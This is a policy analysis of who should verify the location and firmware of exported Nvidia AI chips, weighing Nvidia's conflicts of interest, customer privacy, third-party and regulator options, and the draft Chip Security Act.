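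The log would also be useful to Nvidia as an investor. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank for its customers, some of which are under financial pressure. A lender normally learns of a borrower's troubles months late, from the borrower's accounts. With the log, Nvidia could see idle machines the same day and decide whether to extend another guarantee before anyone else knew of the problem.

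Tunguz (2026) points out in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that the largest cloud companies are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. If one of these companies cut back on attestation as it installed its own chips, the traffic could show Nvidia how fast it was switching. The Fleet Intelligence requirement adds little to this risk, because it applies to neoclouds outside the United States, and Tunguz, a venture capitalist, says neoclouds build no competing chips.

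Nvidia rents out computing through its DGX Cloud, as neoclouds do, and takes a share of the rent at some partners. It could use data on a neocloud's spare capacity or tenants to win those tenants for itself or for a partner. Neoclouds would find it hard to withhold this data because, according to Tunguz, they need Nvidia's balance sheet to finance their purchases. Tunguz also reports that the share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from neoclouds and AI laboratories fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in a quarter as Nvidia tightened its financing terms.

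### Allegations about allocation

Claims that Nvidia punishes disloyal customers are older than Fleet Intelligence. In 2024, Groq's Jonathan Ross said that buyers feared slower deliveries from Nvidia and that many kept their meetings with his company secret. "If Nvidia were to hear that we were meeting, they would disavow it," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Nvidia is allegedly punishing customers with shipment delays*. Nvidia replied that it tries to allocate supply fairly and offers customers other access to computing while they wait, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers*.

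Scott Herkelman, who had run AMD's graphics card business, went further and called Nvidia "the GPU cartel". BTW Media's *Nvidia leverages its market position to manipulate GPU supply* reports that he accused Nvidia of withholding shipments from data-centre customers, computer makers and distributors, and that Nvidia denies it. Herkelman had some inside knowledge because he managed Nvidia's GeForce business, which sells graphics cards for gaming, from 2012 to 2015. But he left long before the AI boom and then spent seven years at a competitor.

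Neither man published an example of a delayed order. According to a letter to Nvidia from Senators Warren and Blumenthal, Ross joined the company after its December 2025 deal with Groq. That makes him even less likely to publish one now.

Competition authorities can demand internal documents, so their inquiries matter more than the interviews. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a Justice Department investigation that began under President Biden. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. Officials have also been asking whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal, in which it licensed technology and hired executives, to avoid a merger review. The latest questions concern Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nvidia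 declined to comment on them.

France's competition authority said in July 2026 that its long antitrust investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A month later, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that the financing Nvidia arranges to help neoclouds buy its chips could expose it to an antitrust suit.

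None of these published allegations involves attestation data, and there appears to be no documented case of Nvidia misusing it. This is only mildly reassuring, because Nvidia has so far required hardly any customers to use the fleet tool, and a customer who got a worse price because of a log entry would probably never find out.

### What a chipmaker knows already

The best argument against worrying about what verification traffic reveals is that Nvidia already knows a great deal about its customers. It has their purchase orders, helps them plan data centres, repairs their faulty chips and receives crash reports when they ask for support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes this argument in support of a bill that would require companies to verify where advanced chips are. The advocacy group argues that a location check accurate to about 50 miles is far less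 intrusive than existing monitoring of power use, which could reveal when a customer is training a model.

The comparison is fair for a customer that already sends Nvidia its telemetry. But Nvidia originally made the fleet tool optional and said customers would manage the data. Under the new requirement, a foreign neocloud that would have kept its telemetry to itself must share it, unless Nvidia lets it send only the identity and location data needed for an audit.

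Sales records also end at shipment, so they can show that 15,000 chips left the factory but not that 9,000 are running in June. When a server maker sits between Nvidia and the final buyer, as with much of Megaspeed's hardware, attestation may be the first direct sign of where the chips went. The traffic is useful for enforcement because it provides this information, so it is hard to argue that Nvidia needs the traffic to catch smugglers but learns nothing new from it.

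The Action Fund also tries to calm fears of government surveillance. It says that under the bill, companies would receive the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers from the government but does little for those worried about the chipmaker, which would still hold the data.

### How Let's Encrypt stopped answering status queries

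Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to websites, ran a service that, like Nvidia's, reported whether its certificates were still valid. When someone visited a website, their browser could ask the service about the site's certificate. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) explains that whoever ran the service immediately knew which website a person at a particular network address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have kept it by accident, and a government could have forced it to.

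In August 2025 Let's Encrypt shut the service down, and it now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. Everyone downloads the same list and looks up the certificate privately, so a download doesn't reveal which site a person is visiting. Let's Encrypt made the change mainly for privacy, but it also wanted simpler systems. The service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year.

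Nvidia could do the same for GPU certificates. A list of 10,000 revoked certificates, at roughly 40 bytes each, would take up about 400 kilobytes, so a data centre could fetch it every hour. A regulator would lose little, since a customer's copy would be at most an hour out of date.

The case for a list is in one way stronger for Nvidia than for Let's Encrypt, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies whose GPUs it can count, while Let's Encrypt had nothing to sell to the people whose browsing it could see. But a list would protect only customers who appraise their GPUs without NRAS, since those who use NRAS would still send Nvidia the evidence itself.

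### Other protections and what they cost the regulator

| Protection | What it hides from the chipmaker | What the regulator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local appraisal | Measurements and verdicts | A central record, and trust in the result if the customer runs the check |
| Cached certificate status | The number and timing of status queries | News of revocations since the last copy |
| Attached certificate status | Who is checking the chip | Some freshness |
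| Batching | Daily patterns of use | Early warning |
| Relays | Network addresses | Location by signal delay |
| Anonymous group signatures | Which chip replied | The link between a chip and its licence |
| Short retention | Past behaviour | Old evidence to appraise again, unless someone else keeps a copy |
| Staff separation | Nothing from the company, but customer details from its sales staff | Little |
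| Limits on use | Nothing | Nothing, apart from the cost of enforcement |

**Local appraisal** protects privacy best when the customer also keeps local copies of Nvidia's reference values and revocation data. Nvidia would then see an occasional bulk download. Nvidia says its fleet agent similarly has an offline mode that writes telemetry to files on the customer's own machines. The customer could give those files to an auditor, but the auditor would also need signed evidence, because the customer can edit the files. Local appraisal doesn't keep everything from Nvidia, whose terms require customers to keep records of their commercial use of the software for at least three years after their subscription ends, and allow Nvidia or an independent auditor to inspect those records, normally no more than once a year.

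If a company keeps copies of Nvidia's output (**cached status**) to serve its own customers, Nvidia's terms require it to publish how often it refreshes them and to pass on revocations promptly. A regulator can therefore check whether the published interval is short enough. The terms don't define "promptly", so it would be wise to set a limit in hours.

**Attached status** protects privacy less well for GPUs than for websites. A website fetches a recent signed answer about its own certificate and attaches it to each connection, so the visitor's browser needn't ask anyone. According to heise online's *Schedule published*, this solved the privacy problem but never caught on with browser makers. On the web, the visitor needs privacy, but with GPUs it is mostly the owner, whose machine would fetch the answer. Attaching the answer would hide a tenant or regulator who wanted to check a chip discreetly,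 but Nvidia would still see the owner's queries.

**Batching** means collecting, say, a week's signed replies and sending them all on Sunday. Nvidia could no longer see which days were busy, but it would still receive every certificate, so it could tell if a customer had 12,000 chips in March and 9,000 in June. A chip that vanished on Monday might go unnoticed for six days. Location checks can't be batched, because a server has to time each reply as it arrives.

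**Relays** split the information between two companies, so that the relay company sees who sent a request and Nvidia sees what it contains. The customer encrypts the request so that only Nvidia can read it and sends it to the relay company, which forwards it without the customer's address. But the request includes a certificate that identifies the chip, and Nvidia can look up that chip in its sales records. A relay therefore hides the customer only if Nvidia doesn't know who bought the chip. Relaying also adds delay, which makes location estimates less precise, so a regulator would have to send its timing challenges directly.

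**Anonymous group signatures** can replace a certificate that identifies the chip. A chip proves that it holds a genuine key from a large group, such as all Blackwell GPUs, without showing which key. Intel's older attestation system for SGX used such a scheme. Some versions give each chip a pseudonym that changes every month. With these pseudonyms, the chipmaker in the example could still count 12,000 chips and then 9,000, but it couldn't tell how many were the same chips, which is the information that distinguishes the two columns of the table. Customers would also need a way to connect without an account key, or Nvidia would know whose chips it was counting.

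Complete anonymity is useless to an export regulator, which has to match each chip to a licence. Some group signature schemes let one chosen party identify the signer, and BIS could be that party instead of Nvidia. Chips already in use carry individual keys, so group signatures would probably have to wait for a later generation.

Deleting records quickly conflicts with the tests that repeat old appraisals, because those tests need the old records. Nvidia could send each day's records to the regulator or an independent archive, then delete its own copy after 30 days. Customers would have to trust the archive, and some would worry more about governments than about Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia over fears that verification functions could give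 the US government access to the chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoors. Encryption could keep the archive's staff from reading the records, but an authority with a court order and the key could still read them.

**Staff separation** would let Nvidia's compliance team see which customer a record belongs to while its sales, pricing and investment teams could not. Nvidia seems to be moving the other way, as it says its expanded compliance programmes will allow "deep integration" with its customer, partner, sales, operations and finance teams. Integration has a good purpose, because a salesperson may be the first to notice a suspicious order. But sales staff can report suspicious orders to compliance without seeing attestation records. Even with this separation, both sides will still report up to the chief executive.

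In the policy brief *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania favour rules that keep a dominant company out of certain businesses altogether, partly because a regulator can easily see whether the company has entered one. If the company may enter such a business but must treat everyone equally, someone has to monitor its behaviour. Separating staff inside one company requires the same kind of monitoring, which suggests that it is hard to police. For instance, an outsider might have to review a log of everyone who opens a customer's records.

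**Limits on use** would forbid Nvidia to consult the records when it sets prices, allocates chips, makes investments or competes for tenants. A breach would be hard to prove, but a regulator could test for one with a customer's help. Without telling Nvidia, the customer would switch 3,000 of its GPUs to a local verifier with cached data. The GPUs would work as usual but disappear from Nvidia's records. If an Nvidia salesperson then called to ask about idle chips, that would suggest the sales team had used the records. One call might be a coincidence, so the regulator would want to repeat the test with several customers.

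## Deciding who should appraise and under what rules

Even with limits on how it uses customer data, Nvidia would still issue the verdicts. BIS could accept this arrangement, with or without rechecking some of the verdicts. It could instead certify a third party to appraise the chips, or appraise them itself. It could also split the work, because Nvidia is much better placed to judge whether firmware is genuine than whether a customer has broken its licence terms.

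| | Chipmaker | Chipmaker with back-checks | Certified third party | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Knows the hardware best | Adds BIS's knowledge of licences | Must learn each product | Knows licences, but has few hardware engineers |
| Public cost | Almost none | Staff for the sample | Depends on who pays | Highest |
| Speed | Could start now | Could start now, with checks to follow | Needs servers and certification | Needs staff and software |
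| Confidentiality | The supplier sees the data | The supplier and BIS see it | The supplier sees less | The government sees it |
| Independence | Weakest | Depends on how often BIS checks | Depends on who pays | No chips to sell, but other interests |

### The chipmaker appraises

The case for Nvidia is mainly practical. Its service already works, and its engineers can probably tell a memory repair from tampering faster than anyone else. Taxpayers pay almost nothing, and customers don't have to show their data to another organisation. BIS could draw on Fleet Intelligence without hiring anybody.

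Knowing the hardware is little help in judging a customer, though. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) describes how Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore company. About three weeks before the ownership change, the Commerce Department had blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. An accountant with no knowledge of chips could have found this suspicious.

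Nvidia tried to answer such criticism with the compliance programme it set up in November 2026. Until then it had no chief compliance officer, according to *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* (Estrada, 2026). On 17 November the board created a committee of three directors to oversee national security and export controls. Nvidia said its compliance teams would report directly to this committee and, on daily operations, to Kress, the interim CEO and finance chief. The committee would meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts.

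After Huang's return, Nvidia announced that a new chief compliance officer would report to the chief executive and the board. *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes this as a change from an earlier plan to route the role through a committee. Adrian Balfour, who runs the advisory firm Envorso, told Reuters that reporting to both is normal. He said what matters is "which reporting line carries the authority to hire, fire and determine compensation". It is unclear from Nvidia's announcement which line has that authority.

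Balfour is probably right to stress the power to dismiss the officer, because losing the job would cost the officer far more than a fall in the value of their shares. If a failing verdict cost a $4 trillion company $748 million, an officer with $10 million of its shares would lose less than $2,000.

The programme would be more convincing if the board committee alone could appoint, dismiss and pay the compliance chief, and if the chief could contact BIS without asking Huang. Even then, the directors would answer to shareholders, who profit from the customer's orders. One of the three directors, Stephen Neal, also chairs the committee that already oversaw trade compliance, so he may have to review decisions made under his own oversight.

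### Boeing as the regulator's delegate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers do part of that work. About 1,500 Boeing employees made findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end such delegation across the industry.

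In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans (32%) to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

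The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes showed how the conflict of interest worked inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay that Boeing's analysis treated as potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

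Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. The crashes eventually cost Boeing far more, over $20 billion, but a huge potential loss is a weak deterrent when decision-makers think it unlikely or don't think about it at all.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA now approves each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf and assigns its own specialists to advise them. It can fine managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees. In 2019 the FAA had also taken over issuing the final certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue these certificates again, but only in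 alternate weeks.

BIS could borrow most of this. It could approve by name the Nvidia staff who judge customers, give them a contact at the agency, and seek the power to fine managers who pressure them. Having Nvidia and BIS do the judging in alternate weeks would also be a good experiment. If 99% of a group of GPUs passed in Nvidia's weeks but only 95% of the same group passed in BIS's, BIS would have reason to investigate the difference.

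The FAA precedent is weaker in two respects. The FAA formally delegated its authority and could take it back, while BIS has delegated nothing to Nvidia and would first have to turn its acceptance of Nvidia's verdicts into a permission it could withdraw. Mistakes are also harder to detect with GPUs, because a diverted GPU can run for years without anyone noticing, while a crash exposes a bad aircraft certification.

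### The regulator back-checks

With back-checks, Nvidia would still issue every verdict, and BIS would later test some of them by replaying stored evidence, inspecting sites and submitting cases with known answers. This keeps Nvidia's expertise and speed. BIS needs only enough staff to check a sample rather than every chip, and it can concentrate on customers whose orders give Nvidia the most reason to be lenient.

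The sample has to be large enough to change Nvidia's calculation. Suppose BIS rechecks 20% of Nvidia's customers each year, the same rate as in Gujarat, and recognises a false pass four times out of five. A false pass then has a 16% chance of discovery within the year. For the hypothetical customer with $1 billion of orders, this table shows how large a loss would deter leniency at Nvidia's latest margin:

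| Share of customers rechecked | Chance of discovery | Loss needed if nobody else wants the chips | Loss needed if other buyers take nine-tenths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16% | $4.7 billion | $470 million |
| 50% | 40% | $1.9 billion | $190 million |
| 100% | 80% | $940 million | $94 million |

So modest back-checks could work with penalties not far above the record $300 million fine during a shortage. In a glut, BIS would have to check far more often or threaten Nvidia with a penalty much harsher than a fine.

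Another risk is that BIS will check less after a few clean years, particularly if its budget shrinks. The FAA could have kept more of the certification work on the MAX, but it handed more to Boeing as its confidence grew. It would help if the rules set a minimum rate of checks and required BIS to publish the actual rate each year.

### A certified third party runs the servers

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends a central system that locates chips by signal timing, with physical inspections to follow up leads. At first, companies would choose how to verify location. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or leave the choice open.

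Under CSET's proposal, a single organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is elsewhere, even if the chip changes hands several times. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Whichever of them has that duty, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers that time the replies and handle the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

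This would take away the decisions on which Nvidia would be most tempted to be lenient, such as how much delay to tolerate and when to treat an unresponsive chip as missing. But if Nvidia still had to report the results, it could delay or withhold a bad one. The operator should therefore send each result to BIS and Nvidia at the same time.

An independent operator could also check chips from several companies, so a customer couldn't escape a strict judge by changing supplier, and AMD's customers wouldn't have to send their data to Nvidia. Foreign customers might trust it more than a US agency. It wouldn't need Nvidia's knowledge of firmware to time a signal. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

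That demonstration ran on servers from Google's cloud business. Renting servers saves time and money, but Google designs its own AI chips and competes with neoclouds. A certified operator that rented servers would need to stop the host from seeing which GPUs were replying. The operator would also hold something close to a map of the world's exported AI chips, making it a target for spies.

### Who would pay the third party

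Certification doesn't make a verifier independent. Gujarat certified its auditors too, but they filed false reports while the factories they audited chose and paid them. If neoclouds could choose between certified operators, the operators would have the same reason to be lenient. If Nvidia paid instead, a small operator might get nearly all its income from Nvidia and fear losing the contract.

The costs are low enough to cover with a levy on chips. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that signal timing would require 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Adding Grunewald's $2.5 million for physical inspections of a million chips gives at most $15 million, or $15 per chip, which is 0.05% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Staff and security would add to this, but even ten times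 that total would be only 0.5% of the price.

Exporters could pay the levy into a fund when they make a sale. BIS would then choose the operator by tender and pay it a fixed amount, whatever its verdicts. American bank supervision already works somewhat like this, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is funded mainly by the banks it supervises. BIS would probably need Congress to approve a levy, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids it to charge for considering licence applications.

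BIS should certify at least two operators. If it had only one, it couldn't withdraw the certificate without losing the whole system, and the operator would know it.

### The regulator appraises

BIS sells no chips, knows the terms of each licence, can compare a chip's location with customs records and intelligence reports, and can punish the violations it finds. Software does the routine comparison when firmware is appraised, so BIS wouldn't need thousands of engineers. It could run Nvidia's local verifier or commission its own, and engineers would mainly deal with disputed cases.

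Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has implied that Nvidia needs closer supervision. According to Estrada, he said that if a bank had complied this badly, the OCC would already be on its premises and many executives would have lost their jobs. Bank supervision could be a workable model for chipmakers. Large banks have their own compliance departments, but government examiners also work on site and see the underlying files.

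BIS has few officers abroad, so doing all the appraisals itself would be slow and expensive. Foreign governments may also object to a US agency collecting data from their companies' machines. Beijing has already criticised American chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

BIS also has conflicting interests. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports, and the administration earns money from some chip sales to China. Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen." He was criticising a cabinet colleague, and Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the prosecutors' request. If he is right, though, other parts of the government wanted to act sooner than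 the regulator did.

Dividing the work would probably be best. Nvidia could keep the technical appraisal, and BIS or a laboratory would rerun it to check Nvidia's verdicts. A third party paid from a levy would time the chips' replies to estimate their location, and BIS would compare that location with the licence and decide whether the customer had complied. This would use Nvidia's knowledge of GPUs without letting it decide whether its own customer had broken the law.

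### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It would require Commerce to study the options, report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, and issue a final rule within a year. The original 2025 bill allowed only 180 days, according to Transformer.

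The June text lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- **On-site checks.** Someone audits or counts the chips periodically at the approved site. The text doesn't say who.
- **Company statements.** An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. The bill calls these statements attestations, although no chip has to sign anything. An American company must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips.
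- **Signal timing.** The chip responds to a "trusted landmark server". The text doesn't define "trusted" or say who must run the server.
- **Other methods.** Commerce can approve anything that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Nothing in this list prevents Nvidia from running the servers or auditing its own customers. Company statements would suit an American cloud company with data centres abroad better than Nvidia, which gives up control of its chips when it sells them. But the cloud company would then be vouching for its own compliance, which is a different conflict of interest but hardly a smaller one.

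The text also leaves Commerce a lot of discretion. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, whereas the original bill made reporting compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted by Rehman, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". A June revision replaced that phrase with one that limits the requirement to what is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so Commerce could weaken the requirement by recommending weak checks.

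But the June text would give BIS much of what it needs to do the job itself. Commerce could verify where a chip is and who owns it, keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Violations would carry the usual penalties under export law. Commerce could waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches or changes to a chip's hardware, and it excludes chips inside the United States.

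Congress had not passed the act by 5 December 2026, but may do so within weeks. Lawmakers want to include it in the defence bill along with two other chip bills, on sales of Blackwell chips to China and exports of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That morning, he had asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

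*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and McGuire expects all three measures to pass by the end of the year. The final wording could still differ from the June text. The first things to check before relying on the act are whether it makes reporting compulsory and who may run a "trusted" server.

### The dispute over feasibility

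The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In a July 2025 letter, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated.

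Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different in private. Its representatives never put anything in writing, but he says their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Foster wants the bill to pass and plans to propose stricter rules, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence.

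However, Nvidia's own conduct supports him. Within three weeks of the interview, the company announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use a tool that it says can verify the location of their products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that Bloomberg described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The H100 demonstration also supports him. Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but given the demonstration, this is probably a product decision rather than a hardware limit.

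The association has a stronger case if "feasible" means hard to defeat. CSET concludes that location checks would be affordable and produce useful leads, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It is much easier to estimate which country an honest customer's chip is in than to catch a smuggler who is trying to fool the system.

The dispute also shows why the regulator needs some technical expertise of its own under any arrangement. Nvidia knows more than anyone about what its chips can do, but it bears some of the cost if they have to do more. When BIS asks Nvidia how much signal delay is unavoidable or how long a firmware update would take, BIS should be able to test the answer in a laboratory.

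### What still depends on the chipmaker

Suppose an independent operator runs its own server in Singapore. It times the replies itself, and Nvidia can't make a signal travel faster than light. But the operator knows which GPU replied only because Nvidia certified that GPU's key. If someone copied the key of a GPU in Shanghai to a device near the server, the device could answer in its place, and the operator would pass that GPU as compliant. So the operator still has to trust Nvidia's account of how it creates and protects the keys.

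Nvidia also writes and signs the firmware, so it controls what the GPU measures and reports. The reference values show an outsider that a GPU is running the version Nvidia approved, but not what that version does. BIS would have the same problem even if it ran the whole appraisal itself.

Nvidia could even use this dependence to make a strict verifier look incompetent. If it released new firmware on Monday and sent the reference values to outside verifiers on Friday, every customer that updated promptly would fail those verifiers' checks until Friday. There is no sign that Nvidia has done this, and an innocent delay would have the same effect. The rules should require Nvidia to give every verifier the values before it releases the firmware.

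Several other measures would reduce the dependence:

- **Keys.** Independent inspectors could watch how Nvidia creates keys and test whether anyone can extract them. A verifier could also flag a key that answers from two distant places at nearly the same time.
- **Firmware.** A laboratory under a confidentiality agreement could read the source code and confirm that it produces the published reference values.
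- **Revocation.** Each verifier could keep its own list of keys and firmware that it no longer accepts, so that it wouldn't have to wait for Nvidia to revoke them.
- **Sales records.** BIS could compare Nvidia's list of serial numbers with the records of server makers and customs agencies, since no verifier can notice the absence of a chip it has never heard of.

Each of these still requires Nvidia's cooperation or somebody else's money. Physical inspections remain the best check that doesn't rely on Nvidia's keys.

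### Terms for accepting a verdict

BIS could put the following terms into licence conditions, a contract or a rule under the Chip Security Act. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | What the verifier must do | Conflict it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy | Give BIS its limits for firmware age, silence and signal delay before it appraises anyone, and 30 days' notice of changes | Loosening a limit to save a valuable customer |
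| Logged exceptions | Record every request, including refused ones, with the reason, the approver and an end date | Favouring large customers one case at a time |
| Duty to report refused access | Tell BIS within two working days if a customer refuses or restricts an inspection, and withhold the pass until inspectors get in | Avoiding knowledge that could cost orders or create liability |
| No sales staff in appraisals | Keep anyone whose pay depends on sales away from verdicts, appeals and customer records | Pressure to meet revenue targets, and commercial use of the records |
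| Disclosure of stakes | List pending orders, unpaid bills, shares, guarantees and capacity commitments for each customer every quarter | A hidden interest in the customer's survival |
| Penalties for false passes | Pay a penalty for passes that break the policy or ignore known evidence, and lose the right to appraise after repeated breaches | Earning more from a false pass than discovery would cost |

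The duty to report refused access would have applied to Megaspeed's unopened crates. Nvidia would have had to tell BIS within days, whatever it believed about the customer and even without proof of diversion, because reporting a refusal doesn't require accusing anyone.

The ban on sales staff is not enough if the chief executive can overrule a verdict, because the chief executive then faces the same pressure. The board committee should control the compliance chief's appointment, pay and dismissal. Anyone who tries to change a verdict should have to do so in writing, with a copy to BIS.

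Disclosing a conflict of interest to BIS doesn't remove it. BIS could therefore set a threshold above which the chipmaker may not judge the customer, such as a shareholding or guarantee worth more than $50 million, or pending orders above $500 million. A third party or BIS would appraise those customers instead. The same rule should apply to a third party that does consulting work for a chipmaker or a neocloud.

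The rules on penalties need the most careful drafting. If BIS fined a verifier for every mistake, the verifier would judge honest customers noncompliant to protect itself and would hide any errors it found. A verifier that followed the written policy and used all the evidence it had should pay no fine, even if the customer fooled it. One that finds its own error and reports it within 30 days should pay a much smaller fine than one that waits for BIS to discover it.

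The penalty for a false pass should be based on the value of the orders it protected, divided by the chance of discovery. Current law instead ties the maximum civil penalty mainly to the value of the illegal transactions, so BIS would need a new law to go much higher. Without one, its strongest threat is to stop accepting Nvidia's verdicts. Customers would then have to wait for a slower government check before receiving more chips, which would delay their payments to Nvidia.
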